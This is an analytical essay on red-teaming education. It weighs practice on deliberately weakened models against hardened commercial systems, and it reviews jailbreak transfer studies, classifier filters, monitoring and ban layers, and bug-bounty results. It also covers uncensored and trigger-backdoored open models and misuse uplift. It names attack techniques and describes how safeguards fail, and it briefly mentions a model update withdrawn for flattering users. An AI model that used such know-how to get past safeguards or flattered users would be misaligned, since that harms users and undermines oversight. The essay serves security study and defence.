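Studies of courses usually don't measure skill in attack or defence. In *Thinking Before Prompting*, Nizamani, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2026) asked Virginia Tech students, before and after a computing course, about the security concerns around language models. Of the 272 students who answered both times, 244 agreed to take part in the study. Their later answers mentioned data leaks more often, and some mentioned prompt injection, which had not come up in the first survey. Fewer students said they didn't know.

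These students had learned to name more risks, which is useful, but nobody asked them to attack or protect anything. The researchers counted the topics students mentioned without scoring whether their explanations were right. In a later answer, one student claimed that a model stores all of a user's chats until someone deletes its cache, which is specific but isn't how language models work. The study also had no comparison group, so students may have picked up some of their new vocabulary from the news or other courses.

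A Taiwanese training platform went further by having people carry out attacks. *Hands-On Training Framework for Prompt Injection Exploits in Large Language Models* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest on the platform in which ten teams sent 1,126 queries over seven hours. The model did not reveal its secrets in 88.8% of cases. This figure measures the model's resistance to attack rather than what participants learned, though the paper presents the platform as showing the value of learning by experience. A rising success rate over the day could have hinted at learning, but the paper doesn't report one. Feng and Baker-Robinson's account of the Portland State course likewise describes what students attack without reporting test results.

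Research on phishing, the use of deceptive messages or websites to steal information, shows that stronger studies are practical. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) describes an experiment that randomly assigned people to nine groups of 480 to 534. One group received no training, reward or warning, and its members weren't told when they had fallen for a test email. Without such a group, researchers can't tell how much of an improvement comes from the training and how much from reminding people that they are being tested.

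*Sixteen Years of Phishing User Studies* (2021), a review, lists a study of 40 people in which a game improved performance but standard training material didn't. In another study, of 101 people, a training video made no difference. These results are reasons to compare hands-on practice with reading instead of assuming that both work, although 40 people is a small sample and neither result shows that games teach prompt injection.

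### An experiment that could settle the question

To test whether skills transfer, researchers would first measure how well each participant could attack and defend a simple application. They would then randomly assign people to practise on a weakened model, practise on a vulnerable application built around an ordinary model, or only read. Each group would spend the same time, perhaps six hours, on the same techniques. The readers would get transcripts of successful and failed attacks, so that they differed from the other groups mainly in not having tried the attacks themselves.

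Afterwards, everyone would attack an unfamiliar defended system with its owner's permission. The data they try to extract should be harmless, such as a made-up customer record. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a public contest that could serve as a model. The UK AI Security Institute and leading developers backed the contest, and participants attacked AI agents without knowing whose they were. Hiding the model's name would make it harder for participants to look up attacks already known to work on it. Everyone should have the same number of attempts and the same rules on AI help, and researchers should keep full conversation records to see whether participants adapted attacks or just pasted them in.

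The defended system should not be so hard that almost everyone fails. If 3% of readers could beat it and practice raised that to 6%, researchers would need about 750 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If practice raised success from 30% to 45%, about 160 per group would be enough. A single class split into groups of 25 could reliably detect only a very large effect, such as a rise from 30% to about 67%. Using several targets of increasing difficulty would help, because people could earn partial scores and researchers wouldn't have to guess the right difficulty in advance.

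A separate test would measure defence. Each participant would repair an insecure application. Researchers who didn't know which group the participant was in would then attack the repaired application with prompts that nobody had practised on. They would repeat each attack several times and check that the application still answered ordinary requests. Repeating both tests a month later would show whether the skills lasted.

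If both practice groups beat the readers by similar amounts, teachers could use ordinary models and developers would have little educational reason to publish weakened ones. The best argument for releasing weakened models would be that the group that practised on them was clearly better at defence. If that group improved only at attacking, the release would help attackers at least as much as defenders. The group could also do worse than the readers on the defended system, for instance because Basileak had taught its members to expect a model to comply after three refusals.

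## Whether attacks on weak models work on hardened frontier systems

Practicing on a weak model may or may not make someone a better attacker, but it can give them prompts to try on other systems. A prompt transfers if it works on another system unchanged. Researchers can measure transfer without recruiting learners, because it depends on the two models, not the person. Results so far suggest that prompts found on a weakened model will mostly fail against the best-defended commercial systems. Experts still break those systems, often with the same general kinds of techniques that practice models teach, but they need far more time and skill.

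### Strong attacks and similar models

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied what makes an attack carry over from one model to another. They combined 33 jailbreak techniques with 313 harmful requests to make 10,329 attacks. They ran each attack ten times on each of 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, which produced about two million responses. GPT-4o-mini scored every response from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request).

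An attack's strength on a model is the average of its ten scores. The attack succeeds if at least one score reaches 0.5. An attack that scores 0.9 once and 0 nine times therefore succeeds with a strength of only 0.09.

To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded each model's internal representation of every prompt, a list of numbers the model computes while producing its response. For each prompt, they found the 100 others that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score measures how much the two models' sets of neighbours overlap. For example, the score rises if both models represent a question about baking bread much like questions about cakes and pastry, but falls if one of them instead groups it with other questions that begin "How do I".

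For each of the 380 ordered pairs of the 20 models, Angell and colleagues checked how well an attack's strength on the first model (the source) predicted its success on the second (the target). Their measure is equivalent to how often an attack that succeeded on the target had been stronger on the source than one that failed. Random guessing would score 50%.

An attack's strength on one model better predicted its success on another when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, although some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer. The relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters, but only six of the 20 were that large, and three of those were 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama. When the researchers used extra training to make three models more like models from other families, attacks transferred better, which suggests that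 similarity helps cause transfer.

An attack's strength on the source model can predict whether it will transfer even when few attacks do. Suppose only ten of the 10,329 attacks work on a target, and those ten were the strongest on the source. The prediction would be perfect, but 990 of the 1,000 strongest attacks would still fail. Some of the predictive power may also come from the requests rather than the attack techniques, since attacks built on a request mild enough for most models to answer will score well everywhere. Testing the 313 requests without any attack technique would help separate the two effects.

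The study gives little reason to use a weakened model to find attacks that transfer to other models. If a model gives in to every attack, all of them look equally strong, and the results don't show which would work elsewhere. Basileak comes close to this, since it complies after at most three refusals. DV-LLM still resists about a third of role-play attacks, so its responses provide some information, but the ordinary SmolLM3 would probably provide as much.

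A weakened model probably stays similar to the model its maker started from, so an attack found on Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B is also more likely to work on another small Qwen model than on Claude or ChatGPT. This is a guess, because outsiders can't calculate the similarity score for a model whose developer keeps the weights private. Angell and colleagues tested no model larger than 70 billion parameters, and none of their targets was a deployed commercial system.

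### Transfer into commercial models

Two studies tested commercial models. *JailBound* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks developed on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model succeeded in 20.8% of cases on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, compared with 41% to 61% on six open models. *ContextualJailbreak* (Rodríguez Béjar, Braghin and colleagues, 2026) found that 40 attacks developed on gpt-oss-120b, a large open-weight model from OpenAI, succeeded in 70% of cases on both GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash, but in only 15% and 17.5% on two Claude models.

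In both studies, attacks transferred least to Anthropic's models. OpenAI's models were the second most resistant in the first study but no more resistant than Google's in the second. GPT-5 may have done badly because it resembles gpt-oss-120b, which would fit Angell and colleagues' findings. But Gemini 3 Flash did equally badly, and it comes from a different developer. Forty attacks is a small sample, but the gap between 28 successes on GPT-5 and six or seven on the Claude models is too wide to be due to chance.

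It is less clear whether attacks transfer worse from small models to large ones. The results in *JailBound* fit that idea, since all six open models were smaller than the model the attacks came from, and the commercial models are probably much larger. But the commercial models also had different safety training, and some may have had filters around them. Wu and colleagues didn't separate these possible causes, and they treat them all as hypotheses.

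Their results also give reason to doubt that stronger attacks transfer better. Of the two groups of attacks they produced, the one that generally did better when tailored to a model did worse when moved to a new one. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, it succeeded in 16.1% of cases, against 25.5% for the other group. An attack can fit one model so closely that it works less well on others, which is a particular concern when the first model was trained to fail in a few chosen ways.

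The attacks in *ContextualJailbreak* had also passed a harder test than any weakened model can provide. They were the 40 most harmful that Rodríguez Béjar and colleagues had found against gpt-oss-120b, a model on which handwritten jailbreaks obtained a nearly complete harmful answer to only 8% of requests. A prompt that works on gpt-oss-120b has overcome real safety training, while one that works on Basileak may have overcome only a script.

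### Anthropic's public challenge

Some developers now put filters around their models as well as training them to refuse. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes two such filters, one for users' messages and one for the model's responses. Anthropic first wrote a list of rules, called a constitution, about which content to allow and which to block. For instance, the rules allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. Claude used the rules to write many example prompts and responses of both kinds. Anthropic translated some into other languages and rewrote some in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the filters would learn to recognise the same content in different forms. It also trained the filters on harmless questions to keep them from blocking too much.

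In the first test, 183 active participants spent more than 3,000 hours over two months attacking a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by a prototype. Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on many different forbidden requests. To count as universal, a method had to get detailed answers to all ten questions in a set, and nobody found one that did. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used too much computing power to be practical.

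Anthropic then built a version of the filters that needed less computing and tested it on 10,000 computer-generated attacks. Without filters, Claude's own refusals stopped only 14% of the attacks, and 86% succeeded. With filters, 4.4% succeeded. Anyone who practises on a bare model doesn't face the filters that blocked most of these attacks. On a random sample of 5,000 real conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, a difference small enough to be chance. They also increased the computing required by 23.7%.

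In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week attacking a filtered version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet through eight levels, each with a forbidden question about chemical weapons. Anthropic counted 339 participants, who sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Four participants passed all eight levels, all in the last two days. One of them had a universal jailbreak. Anthropic considered a second participant's method borderline, because it needed substantial changes for some questions and parts of the answer fed in for the last one. The other two used methods that didn't qualify as universal. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

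The four winners were 1.2% of the participants. Their share of everyone who tried may be even lower, because Anthropic's chart shows all 339 participants passing the first level, which suggests that the count leaves out people who didn't pass any levels. The success rates from the ai_gon3_rogu3 contest had a similar problem.

The challenge was easier than a real attack in two respects. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to follow the instructions to find out if they worked. Anthropic also left the filters unchanged all week, so participants could keep refining a method that had nearly succeeded. On a live service, Anthropic could have fixed weaknesses as they appeared and investigated people who repeatedly triggered the filters.

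### What surrounds a hardened model

Developers have since added more layers of defense. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), for a model released in September, describes several that work together, including training the model itself to refuse. For higher-risk uses, classifiers also monitor the model's internal activity as it writes. If that activity suggests that harmful content is coming, the system pauses the response until a separate check determines whether to block it.

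Two more monitors scan conversations. The first is fast and only checks whether a conversation concerns biology, chemistry or cybersecurity. It passes those that do to a slower model, which assesses how dangerous a response is and can block it. OpenAI reviews accounts that trigger these systems often enough. It may then move an account to a stricter version of the model, cut off its access to some abilities or ban the account.

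Patching is the slowest layer of defense. When someone reports a new jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, changes the safeguards and tests them again (*GPT-5.6 System Card*, 2026). A team is available at all hours to do this, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

| Layer | In a hardened system | In a downloaded weak model |
|---|---|---|
| Training to refuse | Developers train the model against known and newly generated attacks | The maker trained the model to give in, or never trained it to refuse |
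| Input and output filters | Separate models check messages and responses | None, unless the user adds one |
| Monitoring | Automated systems look for patterns across messages and conversations | Nobody but the user sees the conversation |
| Account enforcement | Suspicious users face stricter limits or a ban | The user can try as often as they like |
| Patches | The developer fixes weaknesses after release | Existing copies never change |

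A prompt has to get past every layer to work. If it has a 10% chance of passing the input filter, a 50% chance of getting past the model's refusals and a 20% chance of passing the output filter, and the layers fail independently, it works 1% of the time. In practice the layers may fail together, since an encoding that hides a request from the input filter may also hide the answer from the output filter. OpenAI trains its model and its filters separately to make shared failures less likely.

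Bans also make persistence less effective. If a prompt works 5% of the time and a service bans the account after ten failures, the chance of succeeding before the ban is about 40%. Attackers can open new accounts, but each one takes time and may draw attention. A student who has only used a local model has never had to decide whether another attempt is worth the risk of a ban.

A single successful prompt is also less useful to an attacker on a frontier system. OpenAI expects that serious help with a cyberattack would take dozens or hundreds of exchanges, so an attacker who needed a new jailbreak for each one would make slow progress. Its tests therefore concentrate on universal jailbreaks. In Basileak, by contrast, a stage ends as soon as the model outputs one flag.

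Individual prompts stop working as developers patch and retrain their models. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its own tests of cybersecurity jailbreaks, while the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. OpenAI warns that it built its fixed sets of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, which gives a newer model an advantage. Still, if many prompts that work on one OpenAI model fail on its successor a few months later, a prompt developed on another company's three-billion-parameter model has even less chance of working on that successor.

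The extra protection still lets through some requests it should refuse, and it blocks some harmless ones. SecureBio, an outside group that tested GPT-6 Astra's biological safeguards, found that the system refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from about 1%. These requests came from a specialised biology test, so most users would see fewer wrong refusals.

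Anthropic has made similar trade-offs with its later classifiers. On Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, the classifiers detect cybersecurity requests and hand them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic found that Fable 5 therefore performed much like Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tasks. For the next version, Fable 5.1, Anthropic reduced wrongly blocked requests compared with Fable 5 at launch. It accepted that the filters would still block some harmless requests because it wanted a wider margin of safety for a more capable model.

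### How experts break hardened systems

None of these layers has made a system unbreakable. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) works with leading developers to attack their safeguards before criminals do. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, by December 2025 it had found a universal jailbreak for every system it had tested. The answers it extracted were nearly as accurate as those of a comparable model with no safeguards.

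The time needed to break a frontier system's safeguards has risen sharply in some cases. AISI compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert broke the first system's safeguards in ten minutes with a publicly known technique. Breaking the second system's safeguards took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack. AISI expects that a novice would need far longer.

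AISI's seven hours can't be compared directly with the 3,700 hours that participants spent on Anthropic's challenge for one universal jailbreak. AISI's figure is for experts who attack such systems for a living, while Anthropic's is the total for all participants, including the many who never came close. The targets were also different. Neither number is a good estimate of how long a given person would take.

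The difficulty of jailbreaking also varies widely within a single system. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, AISI researcher Davies (2025) put the time needed at five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content. Developers concentrate their strongest filters on the few subjects where misuse could be catastrophic, partly because filters there block fewer innocent uses. Someone who gets past a leading model's refusals on a less dangerous topic could therefore wrongly conclude that the same prompt would work on its best-defended ones.

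Differences between companies are equally large. In July 2026, the research non-profit FAR.AI ran the same automated attacks against four leading models. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports its estimates of what an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak, defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject area. For Grok 4.5, $58 was enough to find an attack that worked in every area tested, and $24 was enough for cybersecurity alone. Gemini 3.1 Pro could also be jailbroken for less than $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with its tools would cost more than $14,000.

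Some of the successful attacks used building blocks that FAR.AI says anyone could find online in about 15 minutes. Prompts that are already public can therefore work on a commercial model if its developer hasn't defended it well. A system isn't necessarily hardened just because it is capable or made by a leading company. AISI found that a model's resistance to attack depended on how much effort the developer had put into its defences, and had almost no relationship to the model's score on a difficult science test.

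AISI found universal cybersecurity jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 Sol in every round of testing up to the launch, some within hours, according to the security company Penligent's account of the model's system card. This is compatible with FAR.AI's result, because FAR.AI recombined known techniques automatically, while AISI's experts had more access to the system than an ordinary user gets. OpenAI also had the chance to fix what AISI reported before FAR.AI ran its tests.

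Skilled attackers can also automate their work. In February 2026, UK AISI reported an automated attack that succeeded against both Constitutional Classifiers and GPT-5's input filter.

Results for the newer systems are better but not conclusive. OpenAI's internal searches found new ways to get GPT-6 Astra to help develop software exploits, and OpenAI then addressed them. Four outside companies found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity, even though they could see which safeguard had blocked each attempt. Anthropic has found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1. Each company set the criteria for its own system, and a limited test that finds no jailbreak can't show that none exists. OpenAI thinks some universal jailbreaks likely exist for any model of this kind.

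### What practice on a weak model may still provide

The names of techniques probably carry over best. In Anthropic's challenge, the most successful methods included encodings, role-play, replacing dangerous words with harmless ones, and prompt injection. Kereopa-Yorke's course on Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B covers several of these, so someone who had taken it would understand a report of how the winners succeeded. They would also know what kinds of attack to test on a system they were responsible for.

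A person can know of a technique without knowing when it will work. Encoding attacks rarely worked on DV-LLM, which probably couldn't decode most of them. A frontier model may understand an encoding that a simpler filter doesn't, which is one reason these attacks did well in Anthropic's challenge. AISI warns that this can make a more capable model easier to attack if its defences don't improve as well. A student who judged encodings by their results on DV-LLM would dismiss one of the more useful techniques for testing a real filter.

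Systematic testing skills learned on a weak model should also be useful on hardened systems. A student can learn on any model to change one part of a prompt at a time, repeat each attempt, record failures as well as successes, and compare the results with those of a plain request. These habits matter more on a hardened system because an attempt can fail at several layers. OpenAI asks its outside testers for complete records of their attacks so that it can reproduce and fix them, and a tester who kept only the prompt that worked would be less helpful.

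Judging outputs may be the most valuable of these skills, since even a convincing answer can be wrong or come from a different model. In June 2026, a researcher claimed to have broken Claude Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic disputed this, saying that some of the outputs hadn't come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. The company added that bypassing the model's refusals doesn't disable its separate safeguards. Anthropic has an obvious interest in disputing the claim, but anyone who claims to have broken a model needs to check which model answered and whether the answer adds anything to what a search engine would find.

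Weakened models could work well for teaching students to judge the answers a jailbreak produces, because small models often give thin or mistaken answers that students could learn to recognise. But as designed, they tend to reward the jailbreak itself. Basileak awards a flag and Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B displays a message that a jailbreak has occurred, and neither requires the student to check whether the answer is any good.

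These are reasons to expect some skills to carry over, but no study has measured whether they do. The evidence that particular prompts usually don't carry over is stronger, at least for the best-defended systems, because it comes from direct measurements. Even attacks developed on a fairly resistant open model failed more than 80% of the time on Claude, and a prompt that does work may stop working after the next patch.

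Expectations about effort probably carry over least well, especially those learned from Basileak's scripted refusals. Participants in Anthropic's challenge sent nearly 900 messages each on average, and just over 1% of participants passed every level. A student used to quick wins may give up too early when testing a real system, and a developer may conclude that a chatbot is secure because it resisted a dozen attempts.

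A teacher can correct this without having students attack a commercial service. The class could first extract a made-up password from a weakened model, then try again after the teacher adds an input filter, an output filter and a limit on failed attempts. Students could record which layer stopped each prompt and how many attempts they needed, then repeat the exercise on an ordinary model. These defenses would be much weaker than a leading developer's, but students would get practice with layers that a downloaded model lacks.

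## Uncensored models and what a weakened release adds to them

Thousands of language models that don't refuse are already available, so someone who wants to misuse one has little reason to pick Basileak or DV-LLM. Jake makes this argument for DV-LLM, and it probably holds for the small weakened models published so far. It might not hold for a larger model, or for a release that included a new way of removing safeguards.

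### How many uncensored models there are

Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for words that often mark an uncensored model and found 8,608 model pages from 1,303 accounts as of September 2025, about 0.4% of the more than two million models on the platform. Hugging Face had recorded 43.1 million downloads of them, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular ordinary model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The number of users is unknown because someone who runs a model on a new rented server may download it again, and 837 of the pages had no download figures.

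The search terms included "roleplay" and "unlock", so some of the 8,608 may be storytelling models that nobody trained to stop refusing. Sokhansanj tested 20 of them on 50 unsafe requests, along with five ordinary models. On average, the 20 altered models complied at least partly with 80.0% of the requests and the ordinary ones with 19.2%. GPT-5 classified the responses, and its labels matched Sokhansanj's on whether a response complied in 99.7% of a sample of 300. Sokhansanj chose the models to cover the main model families and favoured large, recent ones, so the test doesn't show what share of all 8,608 would comply as readily.

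A newer count, 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), separates original models from copies. The company found 3,471 originals that appeared on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies and 547 models made by merging others. It used GPT-5 to sort 17,727 search results and discarded 30% as irrelevant. No one checked a sample by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

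Sokhansanj saw growth in uncensored models slowing in mid-2025, but the slowdown didn't last. In late 2025, a developer released a program that automates the removal of refusals. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original uncensored models a month in the 22 months before the program's release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* reported in May 2026 that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models altered by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024.

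The largest count of uncensored models is the least useful here because it includes any model without proper safeguards, even if nobody removed them. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) identified 11,598 of these models by tracing which models and training sets each one came from. They averaged 15,461 downloads, or about 179 million in total. Seven ordinary releases from Mistral and EleutherAI, two developers of open-weight models, account for about 73 million of those downloads. People mostly download these releases for the same reasons they download any other model, so the total is a poor measure of demand for uncensored ones.

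Most uncensored models are small enough for a home computer, though some have 70 billion parameters. The most common size in Sokhansanj's survey was about 8 billion parameters. A model of that size takes up about 16 gigabytes and fits on a good gaming graphics card. DV-LLM and Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B have about 3 billion parameters and Basileak has 7 billion, so all three are smaller than the typical uncensored model.

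### How a release spreads

Once a model is public, other people can modify and redistribute it, most often by compressing it to run on cheaper hardware. Basileak's makers published a compressed version themselves, but for most uncensored models someone else does this. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies per original, but one prolific maker's 192 originals had about 1,800 copies. The other originals averaged fewer than two each, and a little-known classroom model may have none.

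Three accounts made 52% of the compressed copies, and the busiest takes requests from the public. Sokhansanj found that five accounts supplied 60.6% of downloads. The article's abstract attributes this share to the top 5% of accounts, which would be 65 accounts, but the detailed results show that it was five.

Use of the compressed copies is harder to measure. They made up nearly half of the pages in Sokhansanj's data but only 10.1% of downloads. The download figure looks too low, because one account specialising in compressed copies had 21.5% of all downloads. Compression itself does little to restore refusals. In a small sample Lin and colleagues tested, compressed models complied with 68% of harmful requests, compared with 72% for the models they came from.

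Copies of a model can also circulate without the conditions that its maker attached to the original. Jake requires people to request access to DV-LLM, but anyone who gets access could post a copy without that requirement. Sokhansanj notes that third parties who repost a model on Hugging Face don't necessarily require a login, even if the original publisher did. Lin and colleagues found a third of the 11,598 models they studied on at least one of five other platforms.

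People can also reuse a model by merging its weights with those of other models. The merged model can inherit some of each parent's behaviour. In one case Lin and colleagues tested, the parents complied with 85% and 47% of harmful requests and the merged model with 58%. Someone could use a weakened model as a parent, although merges make up only about 4% of the pages 10a Labs counted.

Hosting companies let people use these models without owning a suitable computer. Featherless' *Ysydy/qwen2.5-jailbreak* (2026) lists a 3.1-billion-parameter model that an individual trained on a custom set of jailbreaks. Featherless offers the model through its own commercial service, but presents it as a tool for academic research and advises against using it in public-facing commercial services. Featherless' *Sanraj/Qwen3-1.7B-jailbreak-finetuned* (2025) lists a smaller model that responds safely until a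 prompt contains certain words, then drops its restrictions. Its maker intended this for research on robustness, but a customer who builds an application on the model without reading the description could expose users to a hidden trigger.

These listings show how easily a research model can become a product, but they don't show that anyone pays for it. Commercial hosting of uncensored models used to be rare. In October 2025, Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on OpenRouter, a service that connects developers to many companies' models. 10a Labs has since described Venice.ai, a company that sells several uncensored models alongside mainstream ones. Venice commissioned one of the uncensored models from a well-known maker, and other people then posted 73 copies of it on Hugging Face.

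Deleting a model's page doesn't remove copies hosted elsewhere. One of the three busiest copying accounts, with 936 compressed models, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs finished collecting its data. The company reports that those models persist elsewhere but doesn't say how many. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts two OpenAI releases from 2025. OpenAI withdrew a faulty update to GPT-4o after people found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than three million times a month.

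### Advertised tools and proven harm

There is much less evidence that people misuse uncensored models than that the models are available. 10a Labs found 1,643 programs on GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and classified 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious. Lin and colleagues had earlier found 229 such programs, and two security professionals who reviewed them by hand judged only 14 (6%) malicious. All 14 were for explicit role-play or storytelling, some of which may be legal, and none was for hacking. The 10a Labs search was wider and may have caught newer hacking tools, but its classifier may also have labeled too many programs malicious. A program's presence on GitHub also isn't evidence that anyone has used it to hurt someone.

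Criminal advertisements also call for caution. They show what sellers expect buyers to want, but the advertised tools may not work or may not exist. Lin and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 posts about uncensored models. Twenty promoted finished tools, and the others taught readers to build their own. The best-known tool is WormGPT, whose sellers claimed to have built it on GPT-J, an early base model with no safety training to remove.

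According to NPR, the Counter Extremism Project, a non-profit, found someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored AI to research an attack on a building. The security company Alice found a forum user who wanted help with scam calls and was recommended a tool that removes refusals. Neither account establishes that an attack or a scam followed. Alice sells safety testing to AI developers, so it benefits from concern about such cases.

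The best-documented harm involves images. Casper and colleagues report that altered open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, citing work by the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes such material, and others. So people do exploit altered open models for serious crimes, at least when a model can produce the illegal material directly. Text models have been implicated too. Lin and colleagues traced Muah.AI, a paid role-play service, to two uncensored models, and cite reports that it had offered role-play involving child abuse.

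None of these accounts includes a completed fraud, break-in or physical attack traced to an uncensored text model. That is weak evidence that such crimes haven't happened, because nobody monitors a model on a private computer. Proof would usually have to come from a police search of a suspect's devices. Even that proof wouldn't show that the offender needed an uncensored model, since NPR notes that people have used popular chatbots with safeguards to plan mass violence.

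### What marginal uplift means

Marginal uplift is what a release lets a person do beyond what they could already do. Suppose someone has a 40% chance of writing a convincing scam email with a search engine and a 60% chance with an existing uncensored model. A new weakened model that also gives them a 60% chance has no marginal uplift. Comparing it only with the search engine would wrongly suggest an uplift of 20 percentage points. If the new model gives them a 50% chance, the uplift is still zero, because they can keep using the existing model.

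The right comparison is therefore with the best alternative a particular person could realistically use.

| Alternative | Why a misuser might prefer it to a small weakened model | Drawback for the misuser |
|---|---|---|
| Search engines, videos and books | More reliable, and videos can show hands-on work | Don't write text to order |
| Ordinary open-weight model | May be larger and newer, and some refuse little | Refuses some requests |
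| Existing uncensored model | Often larger, and made to answer any request | Needs a suitable computer or a host |
| Jailbroken commercial model | Knows far more | Takes effort, and the developer may notice |

The total harm a release adds also depends on how many people misuse it. If one in 100 of DV-LLM's 44 monthly downloads went to someone who meant harm, that would be about one person every two months. That person would probably get better results from another model. A small uplift would matter more if the release reached a million people.

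How much a model helps also depends on the user's skill. An expert can spot its mistakes and may save time rather than gain ability. A novice may gain more from correct advice but can't easily recognise bad advice, which small models often give.

### Why a small model probably adds little

The main reason is that small models have less knowledge. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI tested Llama 3 models of different sizes on multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. The 1-billion-parameter model answered about 55% correctly, and the 405-billion-parameter model about 85%. Guessing among four answers would score 25%. If each model guessed whenever it couldn't answer, the small one could answer about 40% of the questions and the large one about 80%.

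Removing the safeguards barely changed these scores. Someone who downloads a weakened 3-billion-parameter model therefore gets the knowledge of an ordinary model of that size, and larger uncensored models are easy to find. The weakened model may also be less convenient to misuse. Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B interrupts its answers with explanations of the attack and descriptions of defences, and Basileak often stays in character as a samurai guarding a vault.

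The most direct evidence on whether language models help novices with laboratory work comes from a trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the trial, 153 people with little laboratory experience had eight weeks in an equipped lab to work, without guidance, on tasks that together resembled producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet without language models. The other 77 could also use the leading mid-2025 models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the developers' safety classifiers turned off.

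Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The difference is far too small to distinguish from chance. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource. If the best models of the time gave novices no clear advantage over the internet, a much smaller weakened model would be unlikely to give them one.

The models may still have helped, because so few people finished that the result is compatible with anything from about a quarter of the internet group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. People with language models did better at growing cells, with 69% succeeding against 55%, though this difference could also be due to chance. They also got further through the intermediate steps. Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in an analysis they hadn't planned, and estimated that the models raised success on a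 typical task by a factor of 1.4, with a range from 0.7 to 2.6.

Language models may help much more with work done on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices with language models to novices with only the internet on eight sets of biology problems that required no laboratory work. The novices with language models were 4.16 times as accurate (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a novice's help, so people more skilled at using them could have gained even more.

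Laboratory skill, which a chatbot can't teach by answering questions, now seems to explain only part of the difference between the two results. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026), a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, examined the conversations from Hong's trial and found that the models often gave wrong advice. One mid-2025 model recommended the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong method for joining them, while a 2026 model got both right. A trial with current models could therefore have a different result.

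Open-weight models have advanced too. Casper and colleagues cite estimates that the best ones are 6 to 12 months behind the best closed models. On that estimate, open-weight models had caught up with the models in the trial by mid-2026. The trial is therefore out of date as evidence about the strongest models someone could weaken. It remains good evidence about Basileak, Vulnerable-Edu-Qwen3B and DV-LLM, because their published weights don't change.

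### Harms that need little knowledge

Small models are easier to defend on biological risk than on harassment, because making a virus takes a lot of knowledge and harassing someone does not. A small model can write a hundred insulting messages to a former partner, or a plausible email posing as a relative who needs money. Its mistakes matter less in these uses, because the sender can pick the best of several drafts.

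Sokhansanj found no consistent relationship between an uncensored model's size and how often it complied. Compliance with a group of requests that included fraud and manipulation rose from almost zero in ordinary models to more than 75% in altered ones. In Lin and colleagues' tests, uncensored models complied with 79% of requests about fraud and deception, compared with 25% for ordinary models.

A small model's limited knowledge therefore doesn't prevent this kind of harm. But if a small model is good enough to write scam emails, so are thousands of existing models, and a scammer gains nothing from one more. Many scammers wouldn't need an uncensored model at all, because an ordinary model has little reason to refuse a request for a polite message about an unpaid invoice.

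A weakness of this reasoning is that every publisher can use it. The makers of the 3,471 originals could each have argued, often correctly, that one more model would make no difference, but together they created the supply that makes the argument true. Each additional release also makes that supply harder to reduce. If Hugging Face removed most uncensored models, those that remained under an educational label would be more useful than they are today to people who want to misuse them.

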